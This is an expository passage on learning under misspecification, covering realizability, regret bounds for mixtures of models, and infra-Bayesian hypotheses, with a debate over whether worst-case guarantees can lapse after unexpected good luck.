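Bottazzi and colleagues found that under-reaction loses some of its advantage when each outcome depends on the one before but every model treats outcomes as independent. Averaging helps a learner match the long-run frequencies, but it also makes the learner slow to use the latest outcome, which helps predict the next. A Bayesian that forgets everything except the last outcome can then do better.

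### Can the truth be in the prior?

Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among a learner's models. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) that this assumption is implausible for any agent acting in the real world. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no model that the agent could compute with would describe the world completely. People, institutions and other programs may also predict the agent's behaviour and respond to it, in which case the environment depends on how the agent makes decisions.

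One reply is that the prior only has to include models close to the truth. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) gives a formal example. The models are decision trees, which approximate a curve with flat steps, so none of them matches a smooth true curve exactly. But the prior gives positive weight to trees arbitrarily close to the curve in relative entropy, and the posterior still concentrates around the truth.

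The mixture argument shows what a close model is worth. For every listed model θₖ with prior weight λₖ,

expected regret ≤ ln(1/λₖ) + T × D(q‖θₖ).

Suppose a learner lists 1,000 equally weighted coins, with probabilities of heads spaced 0.001 apart. If the true probability is near 0.7, the nearest coin is at most 0.0005 away. Over a million rounds the regret bound is 6.9 + 0.6 = 7.5 nats, close to the 6.3 nats for a uniform prior over all coins. Over a billion rounds it is about 600. So a list that omits the true probability can still be good enough for a given number of rounds. If the prior gives weight to models arbitrarily close to the truth, average regret goes to zero.

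This works for a coin because a short list closely covers every possibility, so it does not answer the objection that the real world is too complex for any manageable list to do the same. A learner can also do very badly when the true process is not on its list. Suppose a learner considers only processes with independent rounds and plays a bad action for as long as the outcomes alternate perfectly between heads and tails. Under every process on its list, the pattern soon breaks, so the learner's regret is small. If the outcomes alternate forever, it plays the bad action in every round.

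*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that fears the true model is not among the models it considers, and hedges against this. The concern fades when one of those models explains the evidence well, and the agent's behaviour can cycle as a result.

Infra-Bayesianism goes further and drops the requirement that a hypothesis describe the world completely. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, describes it as a theory for learners that cannot assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, it might specify only that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. Such a hypothesis can be true even if it leaves most of the world undescribed. The learner does not assign probabilities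 within the set, and it chooses the strategy whose worst expected payoff over the set is highest.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that specify one recommended action for each situation and constrain only that action's results.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. In a test where the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. The result is a proof of concept in a setting that matches the agent's worst-case criterion.

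A criticism of infra-Bayesianism is that its guarantees can lapse when events turn out better than expected. Suppose a learner knows that a hot stove burns and assumes the worst about everything its hypotheses leave open. It then finds a coin in its pocket, which none of its hypotheses led it to expect. In the worst case under each hypothesis, the coin would not have been there, so low regret in the worst case does not restrict what the learner does next, and it might touch the stove.

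Defenders reply that the learner would touch the stove only to test a hypothesis under which doing so is worthwhile, and that every learner has to explore. They add that early chemists' experiments may have looked equally foolish. Critics answer that the learner had already finished exploring the stove, and that unrelated good luck should not undo what it has learned.

Both sides accept that the regret bound alone does not rule out touching the stove. One possible remedy is to require the learner to converge to a strategy that remains optimal under small random disturbances. But two infra-Bayesian hypotheses can both be true, one more specific than the other, and there may be no strategy optimal under both.
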